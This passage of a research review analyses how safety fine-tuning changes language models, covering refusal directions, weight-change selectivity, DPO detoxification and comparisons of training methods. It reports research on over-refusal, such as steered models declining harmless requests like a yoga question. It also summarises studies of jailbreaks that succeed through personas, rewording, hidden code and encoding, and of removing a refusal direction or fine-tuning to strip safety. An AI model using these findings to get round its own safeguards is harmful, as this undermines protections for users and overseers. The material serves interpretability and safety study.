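The average values along a few top directions were large for unsafe inputs and close to zero for safe ones. This contrast was sharper after DPO than after supervised fine-tuning, and it grew during training. Positive and negative values can cancel in an average, so the averages alone don't establish that ΔW has little effect on each safe input. However, the paper's plots of $\Delta W a$ for individual inputs drawn at random also show a larger effect for unsafe inputs.

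This selectivity is the step that connects the weights to the clusters, and the Llama checks do not test it directly. They include a related test that compares the space a set of activations occupies before and after training. In Llama-2, that space shifted more for unsafe prompts than for safe ones, and the difference grew in deeper layers. We would expect this if ΔW were selective, but the attention weights or the chat model's instruction tuning could also cause it.

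The models also became less sensitive to small changes in unsafe inputs. Jain and colleagues took the score of the model's most probable next token and computed the length of its gradient with respect to the input, which measures how fast the score changes when the input vectors change slightly. After safety fine-tuning, the gradient was shorter for unsafe inputs and longer for safe ones. They attribute the drop to uniform refusals, since small differences between unsafe inputs no longer matter if they all lead to the same reply. They also expect such a model to be harder to attack. That is plausible for attacks that make small adjustments to the input, but the gradient is little help in predicting how the model responds when the same request is expressed in a very different form.

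Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, dispute the broader idea that a weight difference isolates safety. For each of five Llama and Qwen models, they found the top output directions of the safety or alignment update, then fine-tuned the model further on either mathematics problems or harmful answers. They then kept only the part of the new update that lay along those top directions. Compared with keeping an equally large part along random directions, this made the models trained on mathematics better at it and the models trained on harmful answers give more of them. When they removed the top directions from an update trained on a mixture of the two, mathematical ability and harmfulness fell together. They got the same results with a model safety-tuned by DPO alone.

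These findings are evidence against treating the top directions of ΔW as a safety component that one could protect or remove. They don't contradict the selectivity that Jain and colleagues measured, which concerns the inputs ΔW responds to. An output direction can strongly influence many kinds of behaviour even if ΔW changes activations along it mainly when a request is harmful.

Ponkshe and colleagues also found that activations from harmful prompts and mathematics prompts lay in overlapping subspaces, sometimes with more overlap than between two different sets of harmful prompts. They conclude that safety is not linearly separable, but this does not follow from overlapping subspaces. For example, the points (1, 0) and (3, 0) lie on the same line through the origin, so their subspaces overlap completely, but a threshold of 2 on the first coordinate separates them. The high AUROC values in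 *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* are compatible with overlapping subspaces but hard to reconcile with the claim that safety is not linearly separable.

### Scaling the weight change

So far the measurements are correlations. To intervene, Jain and colleagues multiplied the weight change by a factor $\alpha$:

$$W_\alpha = W + \alpha\,\Delta W.$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the model before safety fine-tuning, and $\alpha = 1$ gives the model after it. Values in between undo part of the training, and values above 1 exaggerate it. If ΔW acts mainly on unsafe inputs, changing $\alpha$ should alter the model's behaviour on those inputs and have little effect on its behaviour on others.

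They tried ten values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1.5. The clusters moved further apart as $\alpha$ increased, both in the artificial language and along the path from Llama-2 7B to its chat version. Raising $\alpha$ above 1 made models trained with supervised fine-tuning more resistant to jailbreaks, with little loss of performance on safe inputs, but it did not bring this improvement for models trained with DPO or unlearning. Adding the ΔW from a stronger method, such as unlearning, to a model trained with supervised fine-tuning also made jailbreaks succeed less often.

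The methods may differ because the attacks that beat the supervised models kept more of their projection on the input directions, though the paper does not test this explanation. Multiplying ΔW by 1.5 makes its effect on every input 1.5 times as large. That might be enough to make the model refuse an attack whose activations keep a small projection on these directions, but no value of $\alpha$ helps if the projection is zero.

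*Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (2024) independently proposed the same operation as a way to get more out of preference training with little extra compute. In *LoX* (2025), Perin, Chen and colleagues applied a version of it to safety. They trained Llama-2 7B with DPO on 65,600 examples from a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, so they had the weights from immediately before and after one known stage of training. When they kept only the six strongest directions of ΔW in each matrix, the rate of harmful answers was within one percentage point of the fully trained model's. They then added those six directions again, multiplied by 1.25, which made that part of the change 2.25 times its original size.

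The aim was to protect the model against later fine-tuning, which often weakens safety training. After further training on Dolly, a harmless instruction dataset, the ordinary model gave harmful answers to 52% of the test requests and the strengthened one to 7%. After training on deliberately harmful examples, the rates were 63% and 9%. After training on school mathematics, the two models scored almost the same on that subject, at 37.1% and 36.5%. Strengthening ΔW clearly affected safety in a model more than two thousand times the size of those used with the artificial language. However, Perin and colleagues tested resistance to fine-tuning, so these results don't confirm the improvement against jailbreaks reported in the artificial language. The success with six directions also doesn't show that those directions affect only safety. Ponkshe and colleagues found that a few directions can be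 enough to restore refusals and still influence mathematics.

### Why jailbreaks get through

Jain and colleagues built several classes of attack into the artificial language. One class mixes a safe task token with an unsafe one, like a prompt that asks for both the history of something and instructions to make it. Another draws its text from a symbol that can lead to both safe and unsafe text. A third uses a task token that means the same as a familiar one but never appeared in safety fine-tuning, like a request in a language that the safety data left out. They also optimised artificial input vectors directly against the model.

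Against the DPO model with the larger learning rate, mixed text succeeded 97.2% of the time, unfamiliar task tokens 96.1%, and mixed tasks 31.5%. Success here means that the model output the tokens the instructions called for. On plain unsafe inputs, the same model scored 11.8% on this measure and 99.6% on producing null tokens. These two figures add up to more than 100%, so they can't be shares of one set of outputs, and the success rates are best read as a comparison between attacks. All three attacks succeeded more often against the supervised fine-tuned model, at 88.1% for mixed tasks and 100% for the other two.

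The researchers then repeated their measurements on the successful attacks. Stronger attacks produced activations closer to those of safe inputs, and the model's sensitivity to small changes also came closer to its sensitivity on safe inputs. With mixed text, the projections onto the input directions of ΔW were essentially the same as for safe inputs. The weight change was still there, but these inputs did not trigger it. As the researchers strengthened the other attack by increasing the number of optimised vectors from one to ten, the separation from safe inputs shrank gradually.

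This fits the idea that safety fine-tuning taught the model a narrow trigger. The training examples had null answers only when both task tokens were unsafe for the text, and the model kept following instructions for inputs that didn't fit that pattern. A model that had learned the underlying rule should at least have recognised a familiar mapping under an unfamiliar token, since it had learned both tokens in pre-training.

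However, selecting only the successful attacks makes the resemblance harder to interpret. Activations in the last layers largely reflect what the model is about to write, so if it is about to follow the instruction, they will probably resemble those of other inputs it follows, whatever the reason for its mistake. The resemblance could therefore be either a cause or a result of compliance. The measurements on ΔW only partly address this problem, because they also come from the last two of six layers.

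*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that chat models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. The researchers compared activations at two positions: the last token of the user's instruction, and the last of the formatting tokens that follow it. At the later position, activations clustered by whether the model would accept or refuse the request, so harmful requests that it accepted clustered with harmless ones that it accepted. From the earlier position, the researchers extracted a direction for harmfulness that is distinct from the refusal direction. Some jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal high.

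To test whether the harmfulness and refusal directions are distinct, researchers added each one to the activations of harmless requests, with a question appended about whether the request could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction usually left it at "No". So a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. The account based on resemblance to safe inputs does not allow for this.

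*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both directions for three classes of successful attack on Llama-3.1-8B and found a different pattern for each. The table gives the measurements from a late layer, taken before the model writes anything.

| Class of attack | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to play a persona | present | suppressed |
| Rewording the request | suppressed | present |
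| Hiding the request in computer code | suppressed | suppressed |

Only the requests hidden in code resembled harmless prompts on both counts, as the account of Jain and colleagues would predict. Qwen-2.5-7B showed similar patterns. The reworded requests are hard to reconcile with any simple explanation, including the one Chua and colleagues favour, that attacks succeed by suppressing refusal. The model complied with these requests even though the refusal signal was present, so a projection on the refusal direction in one late layer does not determine whether the model will refuse.

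Other studies also find that jailbreaks do not all occupy the same region of a model's activations. *TERM* (2026) mapped activations in the 12th layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found some families of attack close to harmless inputs and others in clusters of their own. The maps came from t-SNE, which keeps neighbouring points together but distorts larger distances, so they are better evidence of grouping than of how far apart the groups are. The position of jailbreaks can also change between layers. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026), successful jailbreaks lay between the harmful and harmless clusters at layer 5 and among the harmful requests by layer 15. A simple failure to recognise harm would produce nearly the opposite pattern.

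A model may also recognise the harm only after it has started to answer. Chua and colleagues averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of each reply and derived a second pair of directions from them, one for harmfulness and one for refusal. The persona and rewording attacks gave strong signals on both, much like ordinary harmful content, even though the model was already writing the harmful answer. The code attacks gave weaker signals but were still distinguishable from harmless replies. In models that take images as well as text, *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) found that a substantial share of jailbroken answers contained safety warnings.

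Chua and colleagues used these results to design further fine-tuning that trains the harmfulness and refusal signals to rise together on harmful inputs, both in the prompt and during the reply. This training cut the average success rate of four jailbreak attacks by a factor of 4.67 on Llama-3.1-8B and 4.75 on Qwen-2.5-7B. It also included ordinary examples of refusals, so the coupling may not account for the whole reduction. After the training, the persona and rewording attacks on Llama moved into the region of plain harmful requests, where both signals are high.

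## Does safety fine-tuning build new representations or reuse old ones?

Chua and colleagues' training connected two signals that their models already had. Ordinary safety fine-tuning may do something similar. Pre-training text contains a lot about weapons and crimes, so a model may represent harm before anyone trains it to refuse. Safety fine-tuning would then only need to connect that representation to a refusal. Alternatively, the base model (the model straight after pre-training) may have no suitable representation, and fine-tuning would have to build one.

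If fine-tuning reuses a representation, the base model's activations should already differ between harmful and harmless requests along the direction that the chat model uses. If fine-tuning builds a new representation, the two kinds of request should look much the same along that direction in the base model. Fine-tuning could also combine the two, by adding a new mechanism that turns an old representation of harm into a refusal.

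Jain and colleagues' experiments with an artificial language do little to answer this question. The researchers chose which combinations in the language counted as unsafe, and nothing in pre-training obviously required the models to learn that distinction. These models probably had no earlier representation of harm to reuse, whereas a model trained on human writing may well have one.

### The refusal direction

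Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights. They ran each model on 128 harmful instructions, $D_{\text{harm}}$, and 128 harmless ones, $D_{\text{safe}}$. For the residual stream activation $h_i^{(\ell)}(x)$ at layer $\ell$ and token position $i$, they computed the difference in means:

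$$r_i^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harm}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{harm}}} h_i^{(\ell)}(x)\;-\;\frac{1}{|D_{\text{safe}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{safe}}} h_i^{(\ell)}(x).$$

Suppose two harmful instructions give the activations (4, 1) and (6, 3), and two harmless ones give (1, 1) and (3, 3). The means are (5, 2) and (2, 2), so the difference is (3, 0). The second coordinate varies as much as the first within each group, but it takes the same values in both groups, so the difference in its means is zero.

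The formula gives a separate difference-in-means vector for every layer and position. Arditi and colleagues used the positions of the formatting tokens that follow the user's instruction, so a model with 32 layers and five such tokens would have 160 candidates. They tested the candidates on a further 32 instructions of each kind and chose one per model, which they call the refusal direction. Removing it had to suppress refusal and adding it had to cause refusal, with as little change as possible to the model's other behaviour.

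Removing this direction from a model's activations largely disabled refusal on new instructions and had little effect on most other abilities. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B declined on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. This evidence is causal because the researchers changed the activations and observed the replies.

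Arditi and colleagues call the direction both necessary and sufficient for refusal. "Necessary" is a little strong, because removing the direction from the Llama-2 models had a much weaker effect when the prompt included Meta's default safety instructions. Those refusals seem to have depended partly on something else. Arditi and colleagues also describe their result as an existence proof, and finding one direction that controls refusal doesn't rule out others. Using one direction per model is also partly a convention. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) applies the same formula to 450 harmful and 450 harmless prompts and takes three directions, from layers 36%, 62.5% and 75% of the way through the model.

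Arditi and colleagues also looked for the parts of the model that produce the direction. In the smallest Qwen model, they projected each attention head's output onto the direction and picked the eight heads that contributed most to it on harmful instructions. These heads mostly attended to the instruction itself. A gibberish-like string optimised to defeat refusal drew their attention away from the instruction, and their contributions fell sharply. Random strings of the same length had no such effect. The researchers observed the heads without intervening on them and tested only one string on one model, so this is preliminary evidence of how the direction arises.

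The name "refusal direction" describes the effect of adding or removing the vector. Arditi and colleagues say the vector could equally represent "harm" or "danger", or have no simple meaning. This matters for reuse because representing danger is much more useful to a base model than representing its own refusals.

### The same direction in base models

Arditi and colleagues took the refusal direction from each of four chat models and looked for it in the corresponding base model. They ran both models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and measured the cosine similarity between each activation and the chat model's refusal direction. In both, the similarity was high for harmful instructions and low for harmless ones.

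Arditi and colleagues say that base models do not refuse harmful requests and may respond to a question by writing another question. The refusal direction is therefore unlikely to represent a decision to refuse in these models. The researchers suggest that the representation already exists after pre-training and that safety fine-tuning "hooks into" it.

This part of the evidence is correlational. The direction separates the two sets of instructions in a base model, but the researchers did not intervene on it there. The two sets also came from different datasets, and harmful instructions differ from everyday ones in topic and vocabulary as well as intent. A direction that tracked violent or criminal subject matter would produce similar results. A stronger test would be to extract a direction from the base model alone and check whether it controls refusal in the chat model.

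Even so, the result suggests that fine-tuning doesn't build the whole distinction from scratch. This is consistent with *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, which found nearly equal separability before and after instruction tuning. Fine-tuning could still have enlarged the difference or changed how later layers use it.

### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

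If safety fine-tuning connects an existing representation of harm to a refusal, further training might break the connection and leave the representation in place. Zhao and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning chat models to accept harmful instructions. This intervention reduced refusals but had minimal impact on the models' internal representation of those instructions as harmful.

They also used the harm representation to build a detector called Latent Guard, which classifies an instruction by comparing its activation with the clusters of activations from harmful and harmless instructions. On prompts that use persuasion to get around refusal, Latent Guard was 75% accurate with activations from a Qwen2 model. Llama Guard 3, a model that Meta trained to detect harmful content, was 17.8% accurate.

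Zhao and colleagues studied only instruction-tuned models, so their results can't show when this representation of harm appeared. Safety fine-tuning might have built both the representation and the refusals, as separable things. The argument for reuse therefore depends on both their result and the evidence from base models. The base-model measurements suggest that a distinction resembling harm exists before safety fine-tuning, and the retraining experiment shows that the distinction can survive without the refusals.

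Safety fine-tuning may add something fairly shallow. In the experiment with an appended question about harm, the model usually still answered "No" when steered along the refusal direction. A commenter on Zhao and colleagues' summary on the forum LessWrong objected that "No" answers the question, whereas a real refusal would decline to answer. The researchers replied that they had deliberately restricted the model to "No" or "Certainly", and that the direction seems mostly to carry a signal for producing refusal words. They left open whether models represent the general idea of declining to answer.

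Their experiments also complicate the claim that refusal depends on a single direction, because steering harmless requests along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made models refuse. The harmfulness direction also varied from one category of risk to another, while the refusal direction was more consistent. Several representations of harm may therefore feed into a common refusal signal. Pre-training rewards a model for distinguishing fraud from explosives, since different words follow each, but safety training often trains it to give the same reply to both. A common signal would let one intervention disable most refusals even if the model represented harm in many ways.

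Zhao and colleagues suggest that such a shared signal could also explain why training a model to comply in one area sometimes weakens its safety in others, but they have not tested this.

### Wrappers around old abilities

The idea that fine-tuning leaves most of a model intact predates the work on refusal directions. In 2023, Jain and another group of colleagues fine-tuned models on synthetic tasks, where they could define exactly what a model had learned beforehand. They found that fine-tuning rarely altered the model's existing capabilities and usually added a "wrapper", a small transformation on top of them. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) describes this wrapper as a localised change to the weights of later layers.

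Suppose a model can add two numbers, and someone fine-tunes it to answer every sum with zero. Training could erase the ability to add, or it could leave the addition in the earlier layers intact and teach a later layer to replace the result with zero. The model's answers wouldn't distinguish these cases, because it would always answer zero in both. But if a few steps of further training bring back correct sums, the ability was probably still there, because learning to add from scratch takes much longer.

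Jain and colleagues found this kind of rapid revival in their synthetic models. This is causal evidence about what further training can recover, so it is more informative than finding the old ability with a probe. In safety fine-tuning, the wrapped ability would be answering harmful requests, and the wrapper would be whatever makes the model refuse instead. How closely safety fine-tuning resembles the synthetic tasks is a separate question.

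Findings about real models also suggest that fine-tuning mostly hides what a model could already do. According to Yang and colleagues, Qi and colleagues (2024) found that alignment mainly changes a model's predictions for the first few tokens of a reply, and Wei and colleagues (2024) found that safety could depend on as little as 3% of the parameters. Neither result proves that fine-tuning added a single component that hides existing abilities. Research on toxicity shows that a change can be small, or have most of its effect early in the reply, and still involve many parts of the network.

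### How DPO makes a model less toxic

Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, GPT-2 Medium, with DPO to write less toxic text. They attributed the improvement to a few neurons (hidden units of an MLP). In their account, DPO leaves these "toxic neurons" in place but slightly shifts the weights of earlier layers, which makes the neurons less active. Arditi and colleagues note that, in that work, scaling a small number of MLP weights was enough to undo the change in behaviour.

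To follow the dispute, it helps to write an MLP's output as a sum over its neurons:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i.$$

Here $m_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ on a given input, and $v_i$ is the neuron's vector of outgoing weights, which is the same for every input. The neuron always adds a multiple of $v_i$ to the residual stream, and $m_i$ sets the size and sign of that multiple. DPO can reduce toxicity by changing the vectors or the activations.

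Yang and colleagues tested the explanation on four pre-trained models: GPT-2 Medium, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. They trained each with DPO on 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations, then had it continue 1,199 prompts that tend to elicit extremely toxic text. Detoxify, a separate classifier, scored each continuation by how likely it was to be toxic. DPO lowered the average score in every model, for example from 0.496 to 0.241 in Llama.

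The researchers needed a direction for toxicity, so they trained a probe on the last layer's activations to tell toxic online comments from others. It was more than 91% accurate in every model. To check that the direction affected behaviour, they subtracted it from the activations as the model wrote, which lowered Llama's score to 0.335. With $w$ as the probe's direction, scaled to length one, the drop in neuron $i$'s contribution to toxicity is

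$$\Delta_i = \left(m_i^{\text{pre}}v_i^{\text{pre}} - m_i^{\text{dpo}}v_i^{\text{dpo}}\right)\cdot w.$$

A positive $\Delta_i$ means that the neuron writes less toxicity after DPO. For example, if $v_i\cdot w$ stays at 0.5 and the activation falls from 2 to 1.6, the neuron's contribution falls from 1 to 0.8, and $\Delta_i$ is 0.2. $\Delta_i$ is a correlational measure, because it does not measure whether the model's text would change if only that neuron changed.

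For a causal measure, Yang and colleagues used activation patching. They chose a set of neurons in the original model, set their activations to the averages they had recorded after DPO, and left the other neurons' own settings alone. The share of DPO's effect that the set accounts for is then

$$\frac{T_{\text{original}} - T_{\text{patched}}}{T_{\text{original}} - T_{\text{DPO}}},$$

where $T$ is the toxicity score. When they patched the 256 GPT-2 neurons whose outgoing weights were closest to the probe's direction, the score fell from 0.545 to 0.465. DPO had lowered it to 0.210, so these neurons accounted for 0.080 of a drop of 0.335, or about 24%. Lee and colleagues had used 128 neurons, and Yang and colleagues report similar results with that number.

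The table gives the share for several sets of neurons. The first row covers neurons whose outgoing weights favour recognisably toxic words. GPT-2 had 59 of these neurons, and the other models had between 3 and 14. The shares in the last two rows come from applying the same calculation to the study's toxicity scores.

| Neurons patched | GPT-2 Medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
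| Linked to toxic words | 19.7% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| 256 closest to the toxicity probe | 23.9% | 3.1% | 2.5% | 16.5% |
| All toxic-aligned neurons with positive activations that DPO reduced | 41.2% | 3.1% | 7.4% | 1.6% |
| All neurons that write less toxicity after DPO | 121.2% | 85.5% | 93.8% | 116.8% |

Dampened toxic neurons matter in GPT-2, the model that Lee and colleagues studied, but mostly play a small part in the larger models. Some of this contrast may come from model size, since 256 neurons make up about 0.3% of the neurons in GPT-2 Medium but only 0.06% in Llama. Size can't explain all of it, because Mistral has as many neurons as Llama and its 256 account for five times the share that Llama's do.

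The rest of the effect comes from small changes spread over the whole network. DPO lowered the activations of neurons that point towards toxicity and raised the activations of neurons that point away from it. For example, if $v_i \cdot w$ is −0.5 and the activation rises from −0.4 to −0.1, the neuron's contribution falls from 0.2 to 0.05. Yang and colleagues sorted the helpful changes into four groups, by whether the neuron points towards or away from toxicity and whether its activation was positive or negative before DPO. Lee and colleagues had considered only the group in the table's third row.

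Only 52% to 58% of neurons changed in a way that reduced toxicity. The others increased it, which largely cancelled the reduction. This is why the share of the improvement from a subset of neurons can exceed 100%. The last row leaves out the neurons that increased toxicity, so it should exceed 100% if MLP neurons accounted for the entire improvement. In Llama and Gemma it is below 100%, which could mean that attention contributes too, or that average activations are a poor substitute for the ones each prompt would have produced. The patched models also scored somewhat worse than the DPO models on word overlap with Wikipedia text, so the patches did not reproduce DPO exactly.

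Yang and colleagues also changed the activations without using any from the DPO model, shifting each neuron's activation according to whether its outgoing weights pointed towards or away from toxicity. One setting of this method matched DPO's toxicity scores in Llama and beat them in the other three models, again with some loss of word overlap. Spreading small changes over many neurons is therefore enough to produce an effect like DPO's. Together with the patching results, this suggests the few-neurons account is incomplete, though it doesn't confirm every detail of the four-group account.

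Both accounts describe DPO as reusing old representations, and they differ mainly on whether the reuse involves a handful of neurons or most of the network. In all four models, the neurons' outgoing weights before and after DPO had a cosine similarity of 0.99, so the models still added nearly the same vectors but changed how much of each they added. However, this training taught the models to continue a text in less offensive words rather than to refuse, and a refusal involves a much bigger change in what the model writes.

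### Neurons in other kinds of fine-tuning

Studies that look more directly at refusal also find neurons that matter for safety, though they disagree about where those neurons are. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) locates such neurons, verifies their causal effect, and reports that helpfulness and harmlessness share key neurons. The paper proposes this overlap as an explanation for the "alignment tax", the loss of usefulness that can come with safety training. The overlap doesn't show that the shared neurons had the same function before fine-tuning, since developers also train for helpfulness during fine-tuning.

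By contrast, *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* finds that most safety neurons are in self-attention, so Yang and colleagues would miss them by patching MLP neurons. It also finds that safety neurons make up less than 1% of all parameters and differ between languages. The difference between languages suggests that at least part of the mechanism is narrower than a link between refusal and one general concept of harm, which we would expect to use the same neurons in every language. That would fit the weakness of safety training in languages missing from its data.

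The most direct comparison of neurons before and after fine-tuning is in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model, and concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pre-training. Their models had three kinds of deliberately planted problem: backdoors, emergent misalignment (where training on bad behaviour in a narrow area makes a model behave badly more widely), and subliminal learning (where a model picks up a trait from another model's apparently unrelated output). In the same study, most unlearning methods appeared to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it, which points in a similar direction.

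A neuron-by-neuron comparison makes sense only if individual neurons have reasonably stable meanings. Many researchers have doubted that they do, because the same neuron often responds to unrelated inputs. The companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), argues that a neuron's output is easier to interpret than the inputs that activate it. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two seemingly unrelated inputs, a password-cracking tool and a book of the New Testament, but it promotes the name "John" in both cases. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

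Matching neurons before and after fine-tuning gives only correlational evidence, but switching neurons off or steering with their outputs tests whether they affect behaviour. Shone and Dunlap found that steering with neurons worked about as well as steering with vectors trained for the purpose. Their conclusion about reuse concerns planted behaviours and might not apply to ordinary refusal training.

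High similarity between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning is weaker evidence of reuse than it looks. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, even though their second coordinates have opposite signs. If a later layer uses only that coordinate, the two vectors have opposite effects on it. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) reports a real case in which activations stayed very similar after supervised fine-tuning, but a sparse autoencoder trained on the base model broke them down into significantly different sets of features.

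Some researchers have also found what look like new representations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues, who use crosscoders to study fine-tuning, note that earlier crosscoder work found concepts with no direction in the base model, as we would expect if fine-tuning had built them. But a crosscoder's training penalises large or numerous features, which can push a weak base-model direction to zero, so a direction missing from the crosscoder may still exist in the base model.

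## Do different training methods change the model in different ways?

In the artificial language that Jain and colleagues used, supervised fine-tuning, DPO and unlearning all separated unsafe inputs from safe ones, and differed mainly in how far apart they moved them. Nguyen and colleagues made a similar comparison in full-sized models. They trained each of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B with three methods, then looked for differences in how the nine models produce a refusal.

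Two of the methods were supervised fine-tuning, on plain answers and on answers that start with reasoning about the request. The remaining method, odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), also uses bad answers. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, write its loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} - \lambda\log\sigma(\Delta),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is the ordinary supervised loss, $\Delta$ is the log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one, and $\lambda$ sets how much the comparison counts. With $\lambda$ at zero, this is plain supervised fine-tuning. Unlike DPO, it needs no frozen copy of the model.

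The training data was only partly matched across methods, although Nguyen and colleagues call it matched. Both supervised methods used 16,000 harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset and 4,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. ORPO requires a rejected answer for every prompt, so the researchers matched the 4,000 prompts against the original BeaverTails data, which produced 11,179 examples. The ORPO models therefore saw different examples, and probably a larger share of them concerned safety. Qwen may also have had some safety training before the experiment. The researchers say they started from base models, but they describe Qwen3-8B as a reasoning model whose thinking mode they switched on for one method and off for the others. Before their training, it complied with 33.3% of the harmful requests in StrongREJECT, compared with 65.5% for Llama and 72.1% for Gemma.

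The table shows the share of harmful requests each trained model complied with on two test sets, and the share of harmless XSTest prompts it refused.

| Model | Method | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT | Wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | plain | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| Llama | reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| Llama | ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma | plain | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
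| Gemma | reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemma | ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen | plain | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| Qwen | reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| Qwen | ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

ORPO did best against harmful requests in all three models, though its lead in Qwen on StrongREJECT was well within the margin of error. The reasoning version of Gemma was the only model that became much safer without refusing many harmless prompts, but it scored about 42% on 200 general-knowledge questions, compared with about 53% for the plain version.

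### Directions, layers and components

The methods left the models with different refusal directions. In all three models, training moved the direction away from the base model's, and the plain and ORPO directions stayed closer to each other than either was to the reasoning direction. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between the plain and ORPO directions fell from 0.8 in the middle layers to 0.72 in the late ones. When the researchers resampled the prompts, the similarity between the resulting directions was above 0.9, so 0.72 reflects a real difference. In the early and middle layers of the trained Qwen models, resampling alone lowered the similarity to between 0.7 and 0.8, so differences between methods there could be partly noise.

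The reasoning models' directions may differ from those of the other models because the reasoning models write an assessment before they answer. At the end of the prompt, they are about to start reasoning, while the other models are about to refuse or comply. This can't be the whole explanation, because the reasoning version of Llama often refused plainly harmful requests without writing any reasoning first, and its direction still differed.

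To find which parts of each model cause refusals, the researchers patched activations from harmless prompts into runs on harmful ones. They scored the effect as

$$\frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{harmful}}}{L_{\text{harmless}} - L_{\text{harmful}}},$$

where $L$ is the score of the likeliest refusal token minus that of the likeliest compliance token. If $L$ is 6 on the harmful prompt and −4 on the harmless one, a patch that lowers it to 1 has an effect of 0.5. A patch that raises it to 8 has an effect of −0.2, which means that the original activation was holding refusal back.

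The largest effects were in late layers under every method. The researchers then individually patched whole MLPs and the leading attention heads in the five most important layers.

| Model | Plain | Reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | one head in layer 30 (−0.33) | MLP in layer 31 (+0.90) | spread over several MLPs |
| Gemma | nearly even (+0.24 to +0.47) | MLP in layer 39 (−0.44) | nearly even (+0.24 to +0.47) |
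| Qwen | MLPs | MLP in layer 31 (−0.36) | MLP in layer 32 (+0.48) |

In Llama and Gemma, which components mattered most depended on the training method, while in Qwen the MLPs mattered most whichever method the researchers used. An MLP is a much larger unit than an attention head. Llama and Qwen have 32 heads and one MLP in each layer, so a single MLP will often have a bigger effect than any single head.

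Steering also worked differently between versions. In the reasoning version of Gemma, adding the refusal direction in the layers where it was largest relative to the activations cut the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks from 36.0% to 17.2%. Adding it in the layers with the largest patching effects cut the rate only from 38.0% to 32.8%. The gap between the two layer choices was smaller in the plain version. Activations grow from layer to layer, so adding a vector of the same size changes them proportionally less in later layers, which might explain some of the gap.

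### Does internal structure predict weakness?

StrongREJECT has 60 prompts in each of seven classes. The request is stated directly in one class, framed misleadingly in four, for example as role-play, and written with encoded letters in two. After plain training, Llama complied with 65% of the role-play prompts and Gemma with roughly 50% to 60% of the framed ones. In the reasoning versions these rates fell to about 20% or less, and the ORPO versions refused nearly everything. Qwen resisted framing better than the others but was weak against encoding. Even its ORPO version complied with 18.3% of the prompts in one encoded class.

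With 60 prompts, the 95% margin of error for a rate near 50% is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{60}} \approx 0.13,$$

or 13 percentage points either way. The drop in Llama is far larger than that, so the methods clearly differ in which attacks they stop. The harder question is whether the internal patterns explain it. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the plain Llama and Gemma models are weak against framing because their refusals depend on attention heads, which are sensitive to wording, and that Qwen's reliance on MLPs protects it from framing but leaves it open to encoding.

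Gemma doesn't fit this account. According to the patching results, its plain version spreads refusal almost evenly over the tested components rather than concentrating it in heads. The ORPO version has the same even pattern, yet it refused every StrongREJECT prompt, nearly the opposite of the plain version's result. Qwen complied with over 70% of the encoded requests before the researchers trained it. It may be better than the other two models at reading encoded text, in which case the layout of its refusal mechanism has little to do with its compliance.

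The researchers also trained each version only once. McCoy and colleagues' 100 copies of BERT showed how much chance can change a model's behaviour on unusual inputs. Here, even two runs of the same ORPO Gemma differed in whether they refused 18 of 256 harmless prompts. Results from nine models in three families suggest a link between structure and weakness but don't establish one. A convincing test would be to predict a tenth model's weak spots from its internals before anyone attacked it. Nguyen and colleagues say that the structures predict weaknesses that standard behavioural tests miss, but they found these weaknesses with a behavioural test.

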